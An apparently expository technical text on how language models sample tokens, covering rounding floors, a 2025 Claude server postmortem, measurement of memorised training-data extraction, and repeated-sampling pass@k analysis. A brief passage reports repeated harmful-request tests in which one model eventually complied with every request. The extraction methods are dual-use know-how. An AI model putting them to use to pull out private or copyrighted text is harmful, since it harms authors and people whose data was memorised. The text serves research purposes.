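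Like truncation, the floor applies to individual tokens, not to whole texts. A string of fifty tokens, each with a probability of about 66%, has a probability of about one in a billion, but a 32-bit program still draws it at essentially the correct rate.

The softmax also has a floor, but a much lower one. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so a token gets a probability of exactly zero if its logit is more than about 104 below the highest.

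### Drawing a token with zero probability

A token removed by truncation can still appear if the program mishandles the extreme values of u. Suppose truncation has removed the first token in the vocabulary, so the running total is still zero after it. A program that outputs the first token whose total is *at least* u, instead of *above* u, will output the removed token whenever u is exactly zero. With 16.8 million possible values of u, this happens about once in 16.8 million draws. A service that generated a billion tokens a day under these conditions would output the removed token about 60 times a day.

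Rounding can also cause errors at the upper end of the cumulative distribution. If the probabilities add up to only 0.9996 and the random draw u is 0.9999, no token's cumulative probability reaches u. A program that then defaults to the last token in its vocabulary may output one that truncation had removed.

In the exponential race, a removed token has an infinite arrival time and can't win unless its waiting time is exactly zero. In that case, the program divides zero by zero and gets "not a number", a special value that some libraries rank above all ordinary numbers when they search for a maximum. Excluding u = 1 prevents this.

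### How rounding flattered masked diffusion models

The floor was high enough to distort published comparisons of *masked diffusion models*. Such a model starts with every position in the text masked, or blank, and fills in the positions over N steps instead of writing from left to right. In the original sampling procedure, the program makes a draw for every masked position at every step, and by far the most likely outcome is that the position stays masked.

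With evenly spaced steps, the chance of filling a given position in the first step is 1/N. A word to which the model gives a probability of 3% therefore has a 0.03/N chance of being drawn in that step, or 3 in a million for N = 10,000. For a word at 0.1%, the chance is one in ten million, which is close to the floor. The procedure splits an ordinary small probability into thousands of much smaller ones. A text of 1,024 tokens takes about five million draws.

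Zheng and colleagues noticed that texts became less varied as the number of steps grew, although more steps should have made the sampling more accurate. Changing the random numbers from 32 to 64 bits restored the variety. To test whether the maximum on the noise had reduced the variety, they also ran a 64-bit version with the 32-bit maximum. Each version produced eight texts in 2,048 steps.

| Random numbers | Perplexity | Entropy |
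|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit maximum | 28.64 | 5.12 |

The perplexity scores use probabilities from GPT-2 Large. Entropy here measures the variety of tokens within a finished text, not the model's uncertainty at one step. A text that used 176 different tokens equally often would have an entropy of 5.17, and one that used 287 would have an entropy of 5.66. Eight texts are a small sample, but the perplexity differs by a factor of four, and the third row closely matches the first.

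Researchers had treated low perplexity as a sign of quality, and by that measure masked diffusion models seemed to overtake comparable left-to-right models at about 2,000 steps. At 50,000 steps their perplexity fell below 15, but one passage from a 50,000-step text was mostly the word "lane". With 64-bit draws, the masked models' perplexity was around 100, compared with less than 40 for a left-to-right model with the same architecture and training configuration. Holtzman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a very low perplexity can be a fault, and in this case researchers missed an arithmetic error because they took the low perplexity as a good result.

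Capping the noise increases the ratio between large and small probabilities, much as lowering the temperature does. Zheng and colleagues obtained a similar trade-off between perplexity and variety with accurate draws at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0.

But they attribute most of the damage to the order in which the program fills the positions. Suppose the model is certain of the word at one position, while at another it gives 1,000 words a probability of 0.1% each. With N = 10,000, both positions should have a chance of one in 10,000 of being filled in the first step. But each of the 1,000 words has a probability of one in ten million in that draw, and by the formula above it comes up at 55% of the correct rate. The program therefore fills the uncertain position in that step only about half as often as it should. As a result, predictable words tend to be filled in first, and the remaining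 words have to be consistent with them.

The effect nearly disappeared with a different sampler, which picks a masked position at random and then makes a single draw to choose its word. Ordinary language models also make one draw per token from the full distribution, and Zheng and colleagues found no notable loss of variety in them at 32 bits.

### Measured accuracy in PyTorch and the 64-bit option in vLLM

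Yang and Pan measured the accuracy of PyTorch's sampler directly. They were studying why another type of diffusion model uses too few rare words, and wanted to check that their own sampling code wasn't distorting the results. They used an artificial distribution with an entropy of 3.2, in which the most probable token had a probability of 38%. In 400,000 draws, the tail came up 0.993 ± 0.011 times as often as it should have. For a sampler with hand-written 32-bit Gumbel noise, the ratio was 0.969 ± 0.048 in 20,000 draws. Both results are consistent with an accurate sampler, though the second is much less precise.

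If the stated uncertainties are standard errors, the tail in this test held about 2% of the probability. PyTorch's sampler therefore appears to draw a group of tokens with a combined probability of a few percent at the correct rate, with a relative error of no more than a percent or two. The test provides little evidence about a single token near the floor. A token with a probability of one in ten million would appear an average of 0.04 times in 400,000 draws, so it would almost certainly be absent whether or not the sampler was accurate.

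vLLM now has a setting, use_fp64_gumbel, that generates the noise for the race with 64 bits. vLLM's documentation for an earlier version of the same code shows no such setting, and in the newer version it is off by default. The probabilities themselves stay at 32 bits even when it is on. That is precise enough, because floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near zero than near 1, and a 32-bit program can store one in a billion with about the same relative precision as 90%.

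A drawback of the setting is that it makes vLLM bypass FlashInfer for requests with top-k or top-p. These requests also benefit least from it, because common truncation settings already remove tokens with probabilities anywhere near the floor. The setting is more useful under plain sampling, when someone needs individual tokens rarer than about one in ten million to appear at the correct rate.

### Faults in Claude's servers in 2025

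Rounding makes very rare tokens even rarer, but a fault in the software that runs a model can make unlikely tokens common. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September of that year. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected how the software chose tokens.

The first of these two began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

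Claude's software typically uses top-p with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, but this doesn't protect against such a fault. Top-p ranks tokens by the probabilities it receives, so a token with a wrongly inflated probability ranks among the top candidates. With correct probabilities, a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer would usually fall outside the top 99.9%. If one appears anyway, a fault is a more likely explanation than an unlucky draw.

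The second fault came from a mismatch in precision. Claude's software computed next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, but the TPU compiler could run some operations at 32 bits because that was faster. Probabilities of 40.1% and 40.0% round to the same value in bf16 but differ at 32 bits, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and added a workaround.

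On August 25 or 26, 2025 (the post gives both dates), its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a bug in *approximate top-k*, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens it returns, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

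If "walk" were lost in the dog sentence, the remaining 7% for "run" and 3% for "drive" would rescale to 70% and 30%. "Drive" would then be ten times as probable as it is under the model's logits. Greedy decoding would wrongly output "run" every time this happened.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though its engineers couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The bug was hard to trace because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. The company switched to an exact top-k method and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision. It warned that the exact method may slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are kept.

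The post doesn't give the share of answers that either fault damaged. Its figures for Sonnet 4, 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, are for requests sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Sampling repeatedly from a fixed context would be a more sensitive test for a missing top token. If "walk" has a probability of 90%, the chance that ten independent draws all miss it is one in ten billion, so even one such batch would indicate a fault. The test would have to run on the servers that handle real requests, because the bug appeared only under particular conditions. Anthropic announced that it would run its quality evaluations continuously on those production systems.

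## How often models reproduce memorised passages

Language models sometimes repeat text from their training data word for word. Researchers can compute the exact probability of any given passage without waiting for a copy to appear in random samples, and then check that probability against sample counts.

### Computing the probability of a passage

The older test, *discoverable extraction*, splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, and the test succeeds if the output matches the suffix exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced this yes-or-no result with p, the probability that one random sample reproduces the suffix. p is the product of the conditional probabilities of the suffix's tokens.

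For this calculation, the model processes the real text instead of generating its own. At each position, the program applies the sampler's settings to the logits and looks up the probability of the token that comes next in that text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) obtains the probabilities of all 50 suffix tokens in a single pass, which takes less time than generating the suffix once by greedy decoding.

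For p to reach 1%, the 50 tokens need a geometric mean probability of 91.2%. Requiring the chance of at least one copy in n samples, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to reach a chosen confidence c and solving for n gives the number of samples needed:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

If each sample has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage, it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of getting at least one copy, 299 for a 95% chance and 459 for a 99% chance. On average, the first copy appears on the 100th sample, but 37% of batches of 100 contain none.

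Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation against real samples. They used Pythia 6.9B to generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the counts agreed with the computed probabilities. The check is a weak test for passages with probabilities far below 0.1%, since 1,000 samples would normally contain no copy of them.

### Passages that greedy decoding misses

The main experiment used 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. The sampler was top-k 40 at T = 1. The table compares the share of suffixes that greedy decoding reproduced with the share that had any probability above zero under sampling. (The second figure for the smallest model comes from a replication by Cooper and colleagues.)

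| Model | Greedy decoding | Possible with top-k 40 | Possible, but missed by greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% | 451 passages |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 774 passages |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 1,300 passages |

Greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage because of a single token. In one example from Pythia 12B, the true token was the most likely one at 49 of the 50 positions and the second most likely at the 37th. Greedy decoding diverged from the passage there and never returned to it, but the passage had a probability of 16.2% under top-k sampling with k = 40, so a user would need about six attempts on average to generate it. For a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player, greedy decoding gave the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games, while the true version had a probability of 9.09%.

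Many of the missed passages are much rarer than these. For Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues report that 4.4% of the passages would have at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 samples. By the formula, each of those 440 passages has a probability of at least 4.6 in a million, and the other 464 of the 904 possible ones are rarer. Greedy decoding reproduced about 130 passages. Sampling needed about 17 attempts per passage before that many passages each had at least an even chance of appearing, so only about 130 had a probability of 4% or more. Someone who tries each prefix a few times will see far fewer of the missed passages than the table might suggest.

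Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding may overstate how much copying ordinary users encounter, since hardly any passage is almost certain to appear within ten samples. But that measure leaves out passages that are likely, but not almost certain, to appear. If 200 passages each had a 50% chance of being reproduced, a single sample of each would produce 100 copies on average, although none was almost certain to appear.

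Greedy decoding can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B reproduced more Enron passages under greedy decoding than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another open model with the same training data. Under sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts.

Conversely, greedy decoding can reproduce passages that sampling almost never produces. If each of the 50 tokens is the model's first choice and has a probability of 80%, plain sampling produces the passage only about once in 70,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues write that the probabilistic test never misses a passage that greedy decoding finds, which is true if any probability above zero counts as a success, but not at the 0.1% threshold they use.

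### One excluded token

Under top-k sampling, a 50-token passage has a probability of exactly zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top k, however probable the other 49 are.

Suppose a passage introduces a character, and the model gives each of fifty names a probability of 2%. Each of the passage's other 49 tokens has a probability of 99.9%. Under plain sampling, the version with any one of the names has a probability of 0.02 × 0.999⁴⁹, or 1.9%. Top-k 40 keeps forty of the names and raises each to 2.5%, so their versions rise to 2.4%. It removes the other ten names, so their versions can no longer appear, even though they were just as probable before truncation.

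Top-k sampling can exclude a passage only if the passage's probability under plain sampling is at most 1/(k + 1). An excluded passage contains a token outside the top k, and at least k other tokens are at least as probable as that one. The token's probability is therefore at most 1/(k + 1), and the whole passage can't be more probable than the token. For k = 40 the limit is 2.4%, so any passage with a higher probability can still be produced. Greedy decoding is top-k with k = 1, so it can exclude passages with a probability of up to 50%.

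With Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes from the Enron emails had zero probability under top-k 40, and top-p 0.9 excluded only slightly fewer. A model can predict text quite well and still exclude most long passages. If each true token independently had a 95.3% chance of being among the top 40, only 9% of 50-token passages would have every token in the top 40.

Small changes to the context can move a token across the boundary. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the Enron test on Pythia 1B, they added the marker that normally opens a text. The share of passages the model could produce rose from 5.27% to 5.52%, a net gain of 25 passages, while the share that greedy decoding reproduced fell slightly, from 0.76% to 0.74%.

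For the surviving passages, rescaling compounds over the 50 steps. If the sampler removes 1% of the probability at each step, a surviving passage becomes (1/0.99)⁵⁰, or about 1.65, times as probable. Stricter truncation can therefore produce more copies when few samples are drawn. With k = 2, about 1.5% of the Enron passages had at least a 10% chance of appearing in a single sample, a larger share than with k = 40. As the number of samples grew, k = 40 overtook k = 2 because it allows passages that k = 2 excludes.

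### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50, again with top-k 40 at T = 1. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

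About 0.6% of random passages from Books3 passed this threshold for Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the highest rate. Results varied greatly between books. For two novels, the table gives the *coverage*, which is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix at or above the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
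| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96.3% of the Harry Potter book and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, its coverage was below 2%.

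Coverage overstates how easily an arbitrary prompt would produce a copy. Fifty tokens are roughly 200 characters, so when suffixes start every ten characters, each character falls within about twenty of them, and coverage depends only on the most probable one. Coverage of 43.26% therefore doesn't mean that 43% of prompts from the book would yield an exact copy half the time.

The result also depends on how much of the book the prompt contains. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The probability that a model copies a given passage therefore depends on both the prefix and the sampler. The models in both studies only continue text, so the figures don't apply to chatbots.

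### Near-copies

A sample that differs from the original by one comma counts as a failure in all of these figures. Allowing small differences means adding up the probabilities of every near-copy, and there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing one token in a 50-token suffix gives about 1.6 million possible strings, and replacing two gives about 1.25 trillion. (Hayes and colleagues print 39.2 million for the second case because they didn't square the vocabulary size.)

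One way to estimate how often a model produces near-copies of a passage is to draw many samples and count those close enough to the original, but rare near-copies are hard to observe this way. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses beam search to find probable near-copies. The sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the total probability of producing a near-copy, because any that the search misses could only increase the sum.

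The difference between exact and approximate copies grows with length. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the start of the first line of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time. They inserted the chapter headings when the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The model produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Yet if the book had 100,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99.9%, the chance of an exact copy under plain sampling would be less than one in 10⁴³.

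### What a small probability shows

A model can give a text a high probability without having memorised it. After "1, 2, 3, 4", the next fifty tokens are nearly certain, whether or not that exact list was in the training data. Researchers therefore have to decide how low a probability the model can give a passage before chance, or general knowledge of how such texts continue, becomes a plausible explanation for a match.

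Cooper and colleagues regard 0.1% as a cautious threshold for memorisation. A 50-token suffix reaches it only if its tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 87.1%, which is usually too high for original prose because many different words could come next. To test the threshold, they looked for text that reached it even though the model couldn't have memorised the text.

One test used Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 passed the threshold in only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These areas contained widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a speech by Barack Obama, which were probably in its training data from other sources. The other test used books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations,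 no passage in Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability above one in 10¹⁵, even with an 800-token prefix. This is strong evidence that a probability of 0.1% for original prose comes from memorisation.

Chance matches are much more probable for other kinds of text. Hayes and colleagues computed the probabilities of 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training. About 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 samples, which means a probability of at least 4.6 in a million, over a billion times the highest value in the novel. Spam is full of stock phrases, some of which may have appeared in other documents in the training data. Almost none of the emails came near 0.1%, so they don't refute that threshold. However, a limit of one in a million would be safe for novels but not for emails.

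Neither baseline accounts for text that follows a template. Another example from Hayes and colleagues is a Wikipedia article about the Polish village of Wygoda Sierakowska. Greedy decoding placed the village south-west of Sierakowice, while the true text, which says "east", had a probability of 9.74%. Wikipedia has thousands of nearly identical articles about Polish villages, and a model that had learned the template and guessed among eight compass directions would be right 12.5% of the time. The same may apply to the handball player, since someone born in 1961 could have competed in either 1984 or 1988. In such cases, a probability of 9% is weak evidence that the model memorised that particular article. A fair baseline would use articles of the same type that the model has never seen.

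*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a passage's probability as evidence of memorisation only if it reaches a threshold computed from text outside the training data. It applies the same rule to the combined probability of near-copies. How well this works will depend on whether the comparison text is as predictable as the passage being tested.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish evidence of memorisation from practical risk. A passage with a 0.1% chance of being reproduced takes an average of 1,000 attempts to appear, and a user who doesn't already have the text can't tell which of the 1,000 outputs is correct. They suggest that copyright law may therefore need a higher bar than science does. But if a million users of a popular service entered the same prefix, they would receive about 1,000 exact copies between them.

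## Rare correct solutions in repeated attempts

Unlike a memorised passage, a correct answer to a programming or mathematics problem can often be recognised automatically, by running the code against tests or checking a proof line by line. A solution with a 0.1% probability is then useful, because the user can sample thousands of answers and keep one that passes.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

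Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated sampling helps. Their title alludes to the monkeys that would eventually type any text if they hit typewriter keys at random for long enough. They used five tasks:

- 128 problems from GSM8K
- 128 problems from MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems
- 130 theorems to prove in Lean, a language with an automatic proof checker
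- 140 programming-competition problems from CodeContests
- SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported issues from real software projects

They drew 10,000 independent answers to each problem, but only 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange between the model and a set of software tools. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

| Model | Task | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, all attempts |
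|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores themselves are now of historical interest.

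The zeros for Pythia don't show that it could never write a correct program. If each attempt had a 0.03% chance of being correct, about one in twenty batches of 10,000 attempts would contain no correct program. The sampler also used top-p 0.95 on this task, which may have removed a token that every correct program needed. For the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 without top-p, which makes rare tokens rarer but removes none. On SWE-bench Lite, they chose a temperature of 1.6 after trying four values on 50 issues. With a checker and many attempts, an incoherent answer only wastes computing time.

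An attempt at a GSM8K or MATH problem counts as correct if its final answer matches the answer key, even if the reasoning is wrong. Pythia 160M's 57% probably includes many lucky guesses, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 correct GSM8K answers by Llama 3 8B and found it valid in 96. For the five problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 answers. Three of the other four answers were to a problem whose answer key is wrong, giving an average loss of $3 per horse race instead of $3.50. Llama 3 8B sometimes made an error that led to $3 and was marked correct. The larger Llama 3 70B never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem on which none of its attempts were marked correct.

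### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with a success probability of s per attempt, it follows from the formula for repeated draws:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over the problems, which is the same as the expected coverage after k attempts.

In practice, s is unknown and must be estimated from samples. If one of ten sampled answers is correct, putting 1/10 into the formula gives a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of five attempts is correct. But this method underestimates pass@5 on average. If s is 10%, the true pass@5 is 41%, while the estimates from many batches of ten average about 35%.

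Brown and colleagues use an estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, which has no such bias. For n samples, of which c are correct, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers. The correct answer is missing from 126 of them, so the estimate is 50%. Averaged over many batches, the estimates come to exactly 41%.

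An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single batch. If none of the n samples is correct, the estimator gives zero for every k. This happens in 37% of batches of 10,000 samples when the true success rate is 0.01%.

### A power law from the hardest problems

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grows slowly and steadily over several powers of ten. They described it with the formula

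coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. The fit was good for most models and tasks, though poor for the Lean proofs.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this slow growth is surprising. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − s)^k, which falls exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − s. A power law falls much more slowly, because each halving of the failure rate requires multiplying the total number of attempts by the same factor.

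They explain the difference by the spread of success rates across problems. Consider three problems with success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.01%:

| Attempts | Problem at 10% | Problem at 1% | Problem at 0.01% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 24.9% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% | 9.5% | 69.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 87.7% |
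| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.995% | 99.998% |

Each problem goes from mostly unsolved to almost certainly solved within about two rows, but this happens at a different point in the table for each problem, so the average rises over the whole range. After 1,000 attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from the problem with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt.

A true power law needs a supply of ever harder problems. With only three, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest one. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below s is proportional to s^b, for some positive b, the unsolved share is roughly proportional to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the unsolved share, and a thousand times as many reduce it to an eighth. Schaeffer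 and colleagues prove a precise version of this. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the converse holds, so a power law in the average requires success rates to be distributed this way near zero.

The data fit this account. For Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. The same held for most models in tests of repeated harmful requests. The exception, a Llama 3 8B model, complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no requests with near-zero success rates, and its average did not follow a power law.

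If we know how success rates vary across problems, we can predict coverage at much larger k. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues recovered the exponent this way with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary curve fit. But n samples per problem can't distinguish a success rate far below 1/n from zero. The method uses the number of problems in that range and assumes how their success rates are distributed, so a long extrapolation depends on that assumption.

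A very hard problem can also use up attempts meant for other problems. Suppose a program has 200 attempts for the three problems above and works on each until it solves it. If it starts with the 0.01% problem, there is a 98% chance that it uses all 200 attempts without solving anything. If it instead moves to the next unsolved problem after every failure, it almost certainly solves the 10% problem and has about a 60% chance of solving the 1% problem. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Bang for the Buck* that moving on after every failure is the best policy when each problem's difficulty is unknown in advance.

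### Correlation between attempts

The average success rate of the three problems is 3.67%. A single problem with that rate would have a 97.6% chance of being solved in 100 attempts, yet the coverage in the table is only 54.8%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that the error always goes in this direction. If s is the average success rate over a set of problems, then

coverage after n attempts ≤ 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

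and the two sides are equal for n above 1 only if every problem has the same success rate.

The correlation ρ between attempts measures how much difficulty varies across problems. If the first of two attempts at a randomly chosen problem succeeds, the problem is probably easy, so the second is more likely to succeed too. In Brown and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 on GSM8K and MATH, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61.

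The draws are still independent once the problem is fixed, so the formula for repeated draws applies. Bay and Yearick checked this on a public set of answers by Llama 3.2 1B, with five separate runs of 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. The remaining correlation within a problem was about 0.0007.

The correlation does limit how much repeated attempts reveal about a model's average accuracy. For that purpose, n attempts at one problem are worth

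n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts at random problems. At ρ = 0.47, 10,000 attempts are worth about 2.1. Bay and Yearick call the limit, 1/ρ, the *correlation ceiling*. Someone who wants to measure average accuracy should therefore add problems, not attempts. Someone who wants to find a rare solution has no such limit.

More attempts raise the chance of solving a problem unless the model's success rate on it is exactly zero. If 5% of problems have a success rate of zero, coverage can never exceed 95%. Bay and Yearick treat a zero success rate as a limit of the model's ability, but the sampling settings can also cause it. Brown and colleagues stopped each Lean proof after 200 tokens, so a theorem that needed a longer proof had a success rate of zero, however good the model was.

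### Voting and checking

Without a checker, a common method is to choose the answer that appears most often. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 1%, one wrong answer has 40%, and many other wrong answers share the rest. In 1,000 attempts, the correct answer appears about ten times and the most common wrong answer about 400 times. Choosing the most frequent answer would therefore give a wrong result, even though a checker would have found a correct answer among the attempts.

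An answer can win a vote without a majority. In the data on Llama 3.2 1B, only 20% of the problems had a success rate above one half, but voting gave the correct answer on 45%. On the rest of that 45%, the wrong answers were so varied that the correct one was still the most common. Voting reached 45% after about 64 attempts and changed little afterwards, while coverage rose to 88% after 256. Bay and Yearick call the share of problems on which the most probable answer is correct the *modal ceiling*.

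Voting can become less accurate with more attempts when a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. For example, a model might give the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and many other answers the remaining 30%. A vote among 100 attempts is then right about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right, because a larger sample identifies the most probable answer more reliably.

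Reward models, which are trained to score answers, did little better than voting in the 2024 experiments. For Llama 3 8B on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from voting or a reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues found unreliable tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues. They also ran solutions that CodeContests lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. When correct answers are rare, wrongly accepting incorrect answers is a bigger problem than wrongly rejecting correct ones. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of being correct and the checker accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, 10,000 attempts yield about one correct answer and ten wrong ones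 that the checker accepts.

### Reinforcement learning from a few attempts

Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, but *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses sampled answers to train it. The model generates several answers to a training problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

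Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used eight answers per problem in their own training runs. A solution with a probability of 1% is absent from all eight with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the program then learns nothing from the problem. It computes the *advantage* of each answer, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment:

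advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight rewards are zero, none differs from the mean and there is no adjustment. In that step, a solution with a 1% probability has the same effect as one with zero probability. If one of the eight answers is correct, it is strongly reinforced, with an advantage of 2.65, while each wrong answer has −0.38. With four correct answers, each would have an advantage of only 1.

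A model attempts the same problems many times during training. Yue and colleagues trained for up to 450 steps, with 128 problems per step drawn from a set of 2,000. Over 450 steps, each problem would come up about 29 times on average and receive about 230 answers in total. If probabilities stayed fixed during training, a solution with a 1% chance per answer would have a 90% chance of appearing at least once, and a solution with a 0.01% chance per answer would have a 2.3% chance.

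In principle, the training needn't remove anything. Many methods subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its starting point, and for a single problem the best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact form:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of every correct answer grows by the same factor. If exp(β) is 1,000, correct answers with a combined probability of 1% rise to 91%, and those with a combined probability of 0.01% rise to 9%. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. Actual training uses a limited number of samples, and adjusting the model for one problem also changes its answers to others, so the result can be quite different.

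### Problems solved before and after training

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B using problems from the Omni-MATH dataset.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
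|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, the model's accuracy in one attempt more than quadrupled, but its coverage fell by 2.9 points. However, in a comparison of six training methods, three had slightly higher coverage on the test problems than the starting model. The GRPO scores in that comparison match those at step 150.

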